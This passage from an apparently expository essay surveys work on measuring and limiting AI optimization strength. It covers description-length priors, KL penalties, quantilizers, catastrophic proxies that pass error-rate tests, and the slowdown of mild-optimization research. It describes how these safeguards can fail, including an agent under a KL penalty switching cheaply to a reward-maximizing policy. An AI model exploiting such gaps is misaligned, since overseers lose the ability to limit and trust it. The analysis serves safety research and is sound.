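The same argument works in the other direction with another interpreter. If c is the length of the longer interpreter, the values of K(x) in the two languages never differ by more than c bits. This is the invariance theorem. So the scores of any result in the two languages also differ by at most c bits, and c does not depend on the result.

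### When the constant is larger than the score

Whether c matters depends on the size of the scores. Ebtekar and Hutter consider a deliberately pessimistic case in which each interpreter takes about 12 gibibytes (about 100 billion bits), far more than any practical interpreter they know of. In physical units of entropy, that is less than a trillionth of a joule per kelvin, which is negligible for anything large enough to see.

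The scores in this field are much smaller. The satisficing parcel agent's two thresholds were 1.3 and 13.3 bits, and a score of 40 bits means odds of one in a trillion. Even a very compact interpreter of 1,000 bits would allow a disagreement many times larger than these scores, so a 10-bit cap could be strict in one language and allow almost anything in another.

No program can compute K(x) for every x, either. A computer can run all the short programs side by side and keep track of the shortest one that has printed x so far, but a shorter program that is still running might print x later. So the estimate of K(x) can only fall, and so can the estimated score.

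For a cap, this is the better direction of error, because an agent that acts only once the estimated score of its plan is below the cap will never exceed the cap. But it may wait a very long time before carrying out a harmless plan, and in general it can't tell whether the plan is over the cap or the calculation needs more time.

### Rigging the language

Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007), one of the metrics that MIRI's 2016 agenda mentioned, uses a universal prior to average an agent's performance over all computable environments. If V(π, μ) is the expected reward of agent π in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent's intelligence is

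Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence gives more weight to simpler environments. They acknowledged that changing the computer used to define simplicity could change which of two agents scores higher, but found that natural choices of computer had little effect on how some simple agents ranked.

Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, shows how much the choice of computer can matter. He builds a computer on which the one-bit program "1" runs an environment of his choice. Every ordinary program still works but needs a long row of zeros in front of it. With 21 zeros, the chosen environment has a weight of 1/2, and all the others together have less than a millionth.

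If the chosen environment is a game of checkers, an agent's intelligence is half its checkers result plus an amount smaller than a millionth. A program that plays perfect checkers and can do nothing else therefore comes within a millionth of the highest possible score. The invariance theorem still holds for this computer, and in one direction the theorem's constant is only 21 bits.

In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) extend the criticism to AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward under a universal prior. For any computable policy, they give a large weight in the prior to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. AIXI then follows the policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so. Because it never deviates, it never learns that deviating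 would not actually end its rewards.

If the tiny reward is a thousandth of the maximum, the rigged computer needs only 10 extra bits to run ordinary programs. Leike and Hutter can bring almost any policy, including one that does nothing, close to the maximum intelligence score by choosing the computer.

For prediction, the constant is much less harmful. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the computer changes the number of wrong predictions only by a constant, so a predictor that keeps receiving data eventually recovers from a bad start. An agent that chooses its own experiences might never collect the data that would correct it. Limits on optimization apply to agents, so the constant is a more serious problem for them.

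Rigged computers are contrived, but it is hard to find a rule that excludes them. Leike and Hutter describe an attempt by Markus Müller, who looked for a stable set of probabilities over computers based on how easily each simulates the others. No such set exists. Another idea is to require short interpreters in both directions between the chosen computer and a reference computer, but somebody still has to choose the reference computer. This rule also wouldn't exclude every bad case, since a computer rigged in favour of doing nothing is easy to describe.

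Weighting all environments equally is no better for measuring intelligence. Hibbard considers environments with a fixed number of states, none of which repeats. If all these environments count equally, every agent gets the same score, because the past contains no information about the future. He recommends writing the environments in an ordinary programming language, with lower and upper limits on program length. This is sensible, but it fixes the reference by convention rather than by mathematics.

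Simplicity can also conflict with safety. Suppose the base for a KL penalty is an ideal learner that starts with a universal prior and studies human behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) warns that an agent under this penalty gets an opportunity to follow a simple reward-maximizing policy whenever something simple and unprecedented happens.

The learner must also assign some probability to the hypothesis that people behave as usual until a particular event and then follow a particular policy. If it takes 100 extra bits to describe the event and the policy, the agent can switch to that policy with a total KL divergence of only about 100 bits. More data about ordinary behaviour doesn't increase this total, because the hypothesis predicts ordinary behaviour just as well as the normal one does. A developer who sets a larger KL budget because the imitation has become more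 accurate may therefore be making the agent less safe.

### Entropy without a distribution

Ebtekar and Hutter have a better use for program length, in physics. Standard definitions of a gas's entropy rely on either chosen large-scale quantities, such as temperature and pressure, or a probability distribution over its detailed states. They instead divide the possible states into small cells and define the entropy of a cell x as

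S(x) = K(x) + log₂ π(x)

Here π(x) is the size of the cell. Defining this entropy doesn't require a distribution over the states. If all the cells are the same size, the entropy is the length of the shortest description, apart from a constant. Under their assumptions about how the system moves between cells, they prove that this entropy rarely falls by more than a small amount.

Daniel C, who has worked with Ebtekar, applied this to optimization in an AI Alignment Forum post. An optimizer moves a system from many possible starting states into a few target states. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so different pasts can't lead to exactly the same present. After a robot tidies a room, the information about where everything was must still exist somewhere.

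He distinguishes three types of optimization by where the information goes. The robot can release the information into the surroundings as waste heat, or it can store the information by recording where each object was before moving it. In the third type, the robot already knows the arrangement, so its memory and the room hold copies of the same information, and the robot can erase the room's copy without increasing entropy anywhere else.

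In the earlier room, each of the 50 objects has ten possible places. If the mess has no pattern, describing it takes about 166 bits, which is the amount of memory the robot needs for its record. If every object is exactly one shelf to the left of where it belongs, a short program describes the mess, and a few bits are enough. The length of the description depends on the room and the choice of computer, but not on what an observer expected to find.

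Daniel C concludes that a system's capacity to optimize is an objective property of its state. His argument works well for spare memory, the resource he has in mind. If a demon in a thought experiment has 1,000 bits of memory and has filled 600 of them with data that compress to 250, it can free 350 bits whatever anyone believes about the data. He accepts that the entropy depends on the choice of computer, but relies on Ebtekar and Hutter's argument that the difference is small for realistic computers.

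This is harder to turn into a limit on an agent. At room temperature, carrying away 166 bits takes at least about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules of heat, and a real robot releases vastly more when it picks up one shoe. A cap on the entropy an agent exports would therefore mostly limit how much it can use its motors.

The measure also ignores what the agent wants. Suppose all 50 objects start in the same place and the owner wants them in 50 particular places that follow no pattern. The robot *raises* the room's entropy by up to 166 bits by doing exactly what the owner asked. The description lengths also still depend on the computer, the cells and the way of writing down each cell. These choices can matter with 50 objects, though they barely matter with 10^23 molecules.

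### How much an agent undoes

A universal prior needs exact description lengths to give an exact score. Simplicity is easier to defend as a reference if a rough judgement of what is simple is enough. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses simplicity this way. It measures harm rather than optimization strength, but its definition places a performance on a scale without using the best or worst possible outcome.

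The first reference is the baseline value, V_base, which is the expected total reward if nobody deploys the agent. Any result below this is harmful, but a robot that knocks over a vase also falls slightly below it, so a second reference is needed to measure how harmful a result is. The worst possible value would be too extreme for this, since it represents an agent that deliberately seeks what people hate. The usual worry is about an agent that pursues a goal unrelated to human preferences and causes a disaster as a side effect.

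Their second reference is the orthogonal value, V_orth. It is the expected reward of a random course of events that is independent of what people want and has the simplest distribution, meaning the one that the shortest program describes. For a number η between 0 and 1, a performance V is η-catastrophic if

V ≤ η · V_orth + (1 − η) · V_base

At η = 0, any performance at or below the baseline qualifies. At η = 1, a performance qualifies only if it is no better than a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Multiplying all the rewards by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change which performances qualify.

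In the first example, the world is a position on a 48-by-48 grid. A person wants it near one randomly chosen square and away from another, and has already moved it towards the first. The baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from the improvements the person would later make. The orthogonal value is zero, because without information about the two squares every position is equally good on average. An agent that achieves 3.9 has therefore undone half the benefit.

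Their second example is a Minecraft world in which a player has spent a long time building a city. The world has a billion cells, each with 440 possible contents. In Python, 12 symbols are enough to describe a distribution in which every possible world is equally likely. A world drawn from it is a jumble of blocks with no useful buildings. An equally simple distribution produces a world containing only air. Both would be disasters for somebody who wanted a city, but a city of giant spiders would be worse for the designer in the example, who has a phobia of spiders. Twelve symbols are very unlikely to be enough to describe that city.

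The choice of language matters less here than for a universal prior, because most simple distributions have similar values. Suppose the city is worth 100, the empty world 10 and the jumble zero, and an agent's performance is 55. The agent has undone 45% of the benefit if the reference is the jumble, and 50% if it is the empty world. Two sensible people using different languages could therefore still agree that the outcome was terrible.

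Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could invent a language in which the best city has the shortest description. They consider such languages pathological but leave open whether there is a deeper reason why simple states in ordinary languages are rarely desirable.

Their baseline value also requires predicting what would happen without the agent. This is easier than Demski's problem of removing an existing optimizer from the world, because the agent has not arrived yet, but it is still a counterfactual. The expected values depend on prior probabilities, which represent the designer's uncertainty before working out the details of the environment and of people's preferences.

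### The best that an ignorant agent could do

Marklund and the same two colleagues had used a different reference in March, in their paper with the theorem about how much information a safe proxy needs. They compute it from the problem, as a uniform choice among the policies that tie for the highest expected true reward before the agent learns anything. They call that expected reward V₀.

The idea behind it is that doing serious harm takes competence. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, whereas a very capable robot with an arbitrary goal might rearrange the world.

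A KL penalty then keeps the agent near this base. The optimization pressure λ is the inverse of the penalty's weight β, so more pressure means a weaker penalty. Among the tied policies, the agent chooses each with probability proportional to e^(λf), where f is the policy's expected proxy reward in the environment the agent has learned about.

Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call Goldilocks' law. They assume that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that there is a positive probability that the tied policies differ in true value once the uncertainty is resolved. Under these assumptions, however few bits of information about the true reward a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy within that limit and some λ > 0 give a higher expected true reward than V₀.

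The proof uses a proxy equal to a small multiple of the true reward plus random noise. At zero pressure, the agent picks among the tied policies at random. As the pressure λ starts to rise, the expected true reward changes at a rate equal to that small multiple times the average variance of the true reward across the tied policies. This rate is positive, so a little pressure increases the expected true reward.

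Suppose an agent can press one of two buttons. One is worth 1 and the other 0, and nobody knows which is which, so V₀ is 0.5. The proxy for each button is 1% of its true value plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, so it carries less than a ten-thousandth of a bit of information about that value. The true value has a variance of 0.25, so the expected reward initially rises by 0.0025 per unit of λ. Even unlimited optimization pressure would raise the expected reward only to about 0.503.

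More pressure never hurts in this example, so the law alone does not establish that pressure can be excessive. The separate theorem about the information a capable agent needs establishes that. The law also shows only that a good λ exists for *some* proxy. It doesn't provide a way to find a good λ, or to determine whether one exists for the proxy a designer already has. A reward model trained on human judgements may have systematic errors rather than independent noise.

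The base can also be fragile. It includes both buttons if they have exactly the same expected value beforehand, but only the first if the priors shift slightly and give the first an expected value of 0.5001. Any plan that might press the second button then has infinite KL divergence from the base, so no finite λ lets the agent press that button, whatever the agent learns later.

Marklund and colleagues have in mind problems where the priors are symmetric and all uninformed policies are equally good. These assumptions are plausible for neural network settings whose effects nobody understands yet. They are less plausible for a bulldozer, where leaving the controls alone is probably better than operating them at random. In that case, the computed base would contain only inaction, and the agent could never do anything else.

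In November, the authors rejected the value of random actions as a general reference because random actions do little in some environments and great harm in others. Using the best uninformed policies as the reference instead avoids the harm, but in a case like the bulldozer it does so by making the agent useless.

### An optimizer with a power dial

A theorem can also hold for every possible base distribution, which makes the choice unnecessary. Cross and colleagues took this approach in July 2026. In their model, an optimizer takes a starting distribution p over states of the world, a value function g and a power k, and returns a new distribution. They require four properties:

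- At k = 0, the distribution is still p.
- As k rises, the expected value of g never falls.
- As k grows without limit, the probability of exceeding any value below the highest possible one approaches 1.
- As k grows without limit, the expected value of g approaches its highest possible value.

They need both of the last two properties because some value functions have no upper or lower limit. An agent could otherwise raise its expected value by taking ever smaller chances of ever larger prizes, while almost always ending up with nothing. If the values have limits in both directions, the two properties are equivalent.

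Their main example, the Boltzmann optimizer, follows the KL-penalty formula and gives each state x a probability proportional to

p(x) · e^(k·g(x))

If we multiply every value by 10, the exponent becomes 10k · g(x), so the optimizer behaves exactly as if its power were ten times as high. With two equally likely states worth 0 and 1, an optimizer with k = 1 picks the better state 73% of the time. If the states are instead worth 0 and 10, it picks the better state 99.995% of the time, and so does an optimizer with k = 10 and the original values.

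The preferences are the same in both cases, so k measures strength only after somebody fixes the scale of the values. The four properties don't fix the unit of k either. If we replace k with k² in any optimizer, the new optimizer still satisfies them. Cross and colleagues also describe an optimizer that jumps straight to a best state as soon as k is above zero, so increasing k further doesn't improve the result.

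These problems disappear in the limit as optimization power goes to infinity. Let f be what people value and g what the agent values. The paper calls g catastrophic for f if, for every starting distribution and every optimizer, the expected value of f falls to its lowest possible level in that limit.

A single bad state can satisfy this condition, even though it sounds extremely strong. Suppose there are finitely many states and the state that g ranks highest is the one people rank lowest. The starting distribution must give every state some probability, including this one. By the third property, all the probability eventually goes to that state, and starting it with a lower probability only delays this. If several states tie for the top of g, all of them must be as bad as possible, because for each one there is some optimizer that picks it.

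Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. Each of two trains can go straight or turn, and if both turn, they crash. The agent's values match people's values except in the event of a crash:

| State | Value to people | Value to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
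| Both trains turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The agent's values are catastrophic by the definition above, whatever the starting distribution. But at any particular power, the starting distribution matters a great deal. The next table compares two Boltzmann optimizers. One starts with all four states equally likely. The other starts with a one-in-a-million chance of a crash and divides the remaining probability equally among the other states.

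| Power k | Chance of a crash, equal start | Value to people, equal start | Chance of a crash, one-in-a-million start | Value to people, one-in-a-million start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.0001% | 0.67 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.0007% | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.04% | 0.90 |
| 100 | 99.995% | below 0.01 | 6% | 0.84 |
| 200 | almost 100% | below 0.01 | 99.9% | below 0.01 |

Optimization makes things worse immediately with the equal start, but with the one-in-a-million start it helps for a long time before the disaster, much as in Goldilocks' law. For a designer who has to set k, the starting distribution determines whether the agent mostly crashes trains or almost never does. Both cases count as "catastrophic" because the term describes only the eventual outcome.

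The railway is also an awkward case for the November definition of catastrophe. Sending both trains straight is the best instruction and probably also the simplest. If the simplest distribution always does this, and people would have done the same without the agent, the orthogonal and baseline values are both 0.9, so there is no scale between them. Minecraft is a better example because a good city needs a long description.

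### How accurate the proxy must be

Cross and colleagues also ask how strict a test developers would need to exclude every catastrophic value function. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, |X|, and all values lie between 0 and 1. The test limits how often the agent's values may differ from people's. For a state drawn uniformly at random, the probability that f and g differ must be at most β. Here β is an error rate, not the weight on a KL penalty.

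Their Theorem 4.1 covers people who value some states more than others but consider none of them perfect, so that f is always below 1. A catastrophic proxy can pass the test if and only if

β ≥ 1/|X|

The proof has two cases. If β is below 1/|X|, g passes the test only if it equals f, and f can't be catastrophic for itself. If β is at least 1/|X|, we can construct g by raising the value of a state that people like least to 1. This g passes the test because it differs from f in only one state. Every other value is below 1, so unlimited optimization of g leads to that state.

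The railway has four states, so a test that allows an error rate of 25% can miss the crash. A junction with 20 two-position switches has 1,048,576 states, so the permitted error rate would have to be below one in a million, which amounts to requiring that the proxy make no errors.

If people consider some states perfect, and their values take at least three levels, the requirement is looser. With m perfect states, a catastrophic proxy must differ from f in at least m + 1 states, because it has to underrate every perfect state and overrate a terrible one. In a continuous world, no error rate above zero is strict enough to rule out a catastrophic proxy. Cross and colleagues show that a proxy can pass the test by matching people's values almost everywhere and still have a thin spike at the worst point, as long as the test samples from a smooth spread of states rather than checking that exact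 point.

The finite test draws states uniformly, which reintroduces a base distribution. Describing the crash as 97 different crashes, one for each combination of speeds, gives the railway 100 states instead of four. A catastrophic proxy that gives the top value to just one of those crashes then differs from people's values in 1% of the states instead of 25%.

The theorems show that catastrophic proxies can pass these tests, but not that training is likely to produce one. It would be odd for a neural network to learn a spike at exactly the worst point, and Cross and colleagues expect the most natural proxies to be well aligned when the test is strict. To estimate the risk, they would need a distribution over the value functions that training produces. They suggest a simplicity prior, because there is some evidence that training tends to produce simple functions. But they point out that the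 choice of computer used to define simplicity can make the probability of any particular function arbitrarily large or small, so they would first have to establish which computer gives a definition of simplicity that matches the training process.

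## Why work on the question slowed

Few people have worked on limiting or measuring optimization, and much of what they wrote dates from 2023. The LessWrong forum's *Mild Optimization* page lists 20 posts from 2011 to November 2023, ten of them from 2023. No other year has more than two, and several have none, including 2016, when MIRI put mild optimization on its research agenda.

### One busy year

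The 2023 posts came from a team at AI Safety Camp (a programme for part-time research projects), the Potsdam group that became SatisfIA, and people working on their own. By spring 2024, at least three more had appeared on LessWrong, two of them by the SatisfIA team.

Attempts to define or measure optimization follow a similar pattern. The forum's general page on optimization, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, lists at least eight such posts from 2023. Judging by the titles, it lists one from 2024 and two from December 2025. The page still uses the 2008 definition of optimization power.

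MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel ended their August 2023 post by saying that they didn't plan to do more on the subject for now and that anyone was welcome to take over. Dovetail, Altair's research group, has kept a list of possible measures of optimization strength, including robustness and "retargetability", which is how easily an optimizer can be pointed at another goal. The list includes bits only for systems that come with a probability measure.

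A series of yearly reviews gives rough figures for the number of people involved. They are *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* for 2023, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. Their entries for mild optimization compare as follows:

| Year | Estimated full-time workers | Funder | Works listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2, with a question mark | unknown | 2 |
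| 2024 | unknown | unknown | 3 |
| 2025 | 10 to 50 | Google DeepMind | 4 |

The apparent growth in the last row probably doesn't reflect more work on this question, because none of the four works of 2025 sets out to define optimization strength. One is MONA, a training method that makes an agent optimize over a short horizon while its overseer judges the longer-term consequences. Roland Pihlakas wrote or co-wrote the other three, which are about agents that keep several quantities within a healthy range.

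The estimates are also rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, and a reader found that three papers listed in an unrelated entry do not exist. But the contrast with other work is too large for such errors to matter. The 2024 review estimates that more than 1,000 people work on post-training, which adjusts language models after they have learned to predict text.

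Some of the apparent decline comes from changes in how reviewers labelled the work. In 2023, they gave attempts to formalize optimization power their own entry. By 2025, "optimization strength" was one of several concepts listed under agent foundations, along with decision theory and abstraction. The 2024 review lists *Catastrophic Goodhart* under post-training and *Correlated Proxies* under reward learning, so a count of only the work labelled mild optimization would miss both.

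Theorists also returned to the subject in 2026, in the papers on proxies and catastrophe, but they treat optimization strength as a variable in theorems about other things. Cross and colleagues describe researchers who test an agent's values and then deploy it, after which its power may keep growing, perhaps because it improves itself. Their argument only requires that power can increase. Marklund and colleagues likewise need an optimization pressure that they can reduce until a flawed proxy becomes useful. Neither group needed to define a unit of optimization or to do without a base distribution.

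### A weak agent can still be dangerous

Researchers may also have had a good reason to lose interest, because a measure of optimization strength might not provide safety even if somebody found one. A quantilizer's guarantee comes from knowing that the expected harm of its base distribution is low. According to a comment on the forum post *Explained simply quantilizers*, quantilizing therefore makes sense when designers can easily specify a policy they know is safe but know almost nothing about the hidden cost.

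Being weak is neither necessary nor sufficient for this kind of safety. Suppose one quantilizer has q = 1/1,024 and a base distribution that causes a disaster once in a billion tries. It selects hard, at about 10 bits, but its chance of disaster is at most about one in a million. Another has q = 1/2 and a base distribution that causes a disaster once in ten tries. It selects at only 1 bit, but its chance of disaster could be as high as 20%.

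Now consider any rule that picks plans using their utilities and some measure of strength, but no information about which plans are harmful. Let S be the set of plans that the rule might pick. Nothing in the rule's inputs excludes a world with this hidden cost:

c(a) = 1 if a is in S, and c(a) = 0 otherwise

In that world the rule always does harm, and an agent that picked anything outside S would never do harm. A weaker setting gives a different S, but in another possible world the options in that new set are the harmful ones.

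For example, suppose the parcel agent must use the weakest plan with at least a 0.95 chance of success, and the measure ranks one van below the traffic lights and the spare van. This is a good choice in most cities, but in one city the van's route crosses a worn-out bridge that will collapse just after the van gets across. The parcel still arrives on time, so the plans, their utilities and their strengths are the same as everywhere else, and the agent sends the van. To avoid this, somebody has to know whether vans normally cross that bridge safely. This sort of knowledge, about how ordinary behaviour has turned out, makes a base distribution useful.

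Assuming only that harmful plans are rare doesn't remove the need for a base distribution, because plans can only be rare relative to some distribution. If at most 10 of 1,000 listed plans are harmful, an agent that picks uniformly does harm at most 1% of the time. But this is a quantilizer's guarantee with a uniform base distribution and q = 1, and the bound depends on how the plans are listed.

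I think this argument succeeds against anyone who hopes to get a guarantee from strength alone. It is less convincing as a reason to give up on measuring strength, because it assumes the worst possible arrangement of harms, and real harms usually aren't arranged to defeat a particular rule. The people who asked for mild optimization also didn't expect it to work alone. Arbital's *Mild optimization* treats it as one safeguard among several.

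A limit on strength can help in that role. Suppose a filter meant to stop harmful plans lets through one in a thousand, with its errors independent of each other. If an agent submits ten harmful plans, there is about a 1% chance that any of them passes. If it submits a million, about a thousand pass. Capping the number of plans that the agent considers therefore makes it less likely that a harmful plan gets through. Imposing the cap doesn't require a distribution over plans, but estimating its benefit does, because the filter's error rate depends on what kinds of plan the agent comes up with.

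The 2023 and 2024 reviews both cite a critique of mild optimization by Roger Dearnaley, who thinks the need for it should shrink as AI improves. He argues that an AI trying to learn what people value has to allow for errors in its own estimates, and that one that couldn't do so would also be bad at science. His argument is reasonable for that kind of AI, but an AI with a fixed proxy as its goal could be an excellent scientist and have no reason to doubt that goal.

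### Limits that developers could already use

In 2016, the main obstacle to using a quantilizer was finding a suitable base distribution. Pretrained language models largely remove that obstacle for text, because they assign a probability to every possible answer and learned those probabilities mostly from human writing. Developers can stay close to that base with a KL penalty, or use best-of-n sampling, which a commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers simpler than a quantilizer and almost as good. A company with these tools has little commercial reason to fund work on a measure that doesn't need a base distribution.

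The success of KL penalties doesn't explain the timing of the slowdown very well, though. KL penalties were already standard in 2022, but interest in mild optimization peaked in 2023, and some of that year's work responded to the penalties' weaknesses. The penalties' success better explains why the large teams never took up the question than why the small ones stopped working on it.

The penalties also leave a gap that matters more as developers rely on them. The base is usually a model that imitates people, and an agent can stay close to the imitation without staying close to the people it imitates. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* traces this to the direction of the KL divergence. Good imitation learning keeps KL(trusted‖imitation) small, but safety would require a small KL(agent‖trusted).

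Suppose a trusted person never takes some action, and an imitator that can't rule it out gives it a probability of 1/1,000. KL(trusted‖imitation) is then about 0.001 bits, so the imitation looks excellent. An agent that takes the action every time has a KL divergence of about 10 bits from the imitator, which a loose limit might allow, but its divergence from the trusted person is infinite. The problem comes from not knowing enough about the base distribution, and a measure of strength that didn't use a base distribution wouldn't fix it.

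Developers can also give a model written instructions to show restraint. The 2025 review has an entry on model specs and constitutions, which are detailed descriptions of the values and rules a model should follow. The entry names Anthropic and OpenAI as major funders and says that these documents become more useful as models get better at following instructions. The review lists this work and mild optimization under the same problem, that human values are fragile and hard to specify, so the two compete to some extent for attention.

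A written rule can limit how strongly a model optimizes without a formula. Under the rule "Don't use more resources than the job requires", a capable model should stop after painting one car pink, and an evaluator could usually tell whether it had obeyed because they know roughly what painting a car takes. The evaluator's judgment therefore still relies on a reference to normal practice, even though no equation defines it, and that judgment is least reliable for the unfamiliar tasks where people most want a limit. Developers also can't use a written rule to check that a new model optimizes half as strongly as the last one.

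### A property that is hard to test

Reflective stability is hard to demonstrate in an experiment, which makes it a poor subject for anyone who needs results. The agents in Carey's and Dumas's experiments couldn't rewrite their own decision rules or build successors, so the experiments couldn't show whether agents would do so if they could.

Kinniment (2022), in *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents*, looked at agents whose thinking is part of the world they act on. If such an agent's utility depends heavily on its own thinking, the agent may behave in ways that have no equivalent in an agent outside its world. Designers might then be able to moderate how strongly it optimizes everything else by constraining its thinking. Kinniment called the arguments rough and exploratory, and the idea is hard to test in the usual toy environments, where the agent's thinking happens outside the environment.

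This obstacle has become smaller. Researchers can now let an AI agent write and run programs on a computer and see whether it delegates a modest task to a more aggressive optimizer. But even 300 trials with no such case would only rule out rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. The agent might also not have delegated because it couldn't build a good optimizer, rather than because it was mild.

This kind of difficulty also affects the publication record. The 2025 review tries to include early and unclear work but, by its own account, mostly ends up with "legible work on legible problems", meaning things that somebody can already write a paper about. Its figures may therefore miss people who are still thinking about what mildness should mean.

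### Where the people went

MIRI, which had written the 2016 agenda, announced in its April 2024 newsletter that its top priority was now public communication and policy change, although it would still support some technical research. It had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful about international agreements to halt frontier AI development for a very long time.

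That December, a member of MIRI's communications team commented on a post by Roko on the Effective Altruism Forum that MIRI still did some alignment research, "though much less than before". A lack of money doesn't seem to have forced the change, since MIRI had reserves for about two years when it published its end-of-year update (MIRI, 2024). MIRI's stated reasons were about alignment research as a whole, so they are not evidence that it had found mild optimization to be a dead end.

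Outside MIRI, the work depended on a few people with uncertain support. In a comment on the 2023 review, someone who had worked on catastrophic Goodhart said they had cut their hours at MIRI to do it. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the work several months after it was done. SatisfIA described its approach as possibly "promising but neglected or novel".

Several of the people involved then moved to neighbouring questions. MacDermott worked on measuring goal-directedness, and Heitzig on human power. In 2024, Altair turned to when a system has the structure of an agent. By 2025, Dumas was publishing on model diffing, which studies how further training changes a language model's internals. Perhaps two people were working full time on mild optimization in 2023, so a few moves like these could explain much of the slowdown, whether or not the question has an answer.
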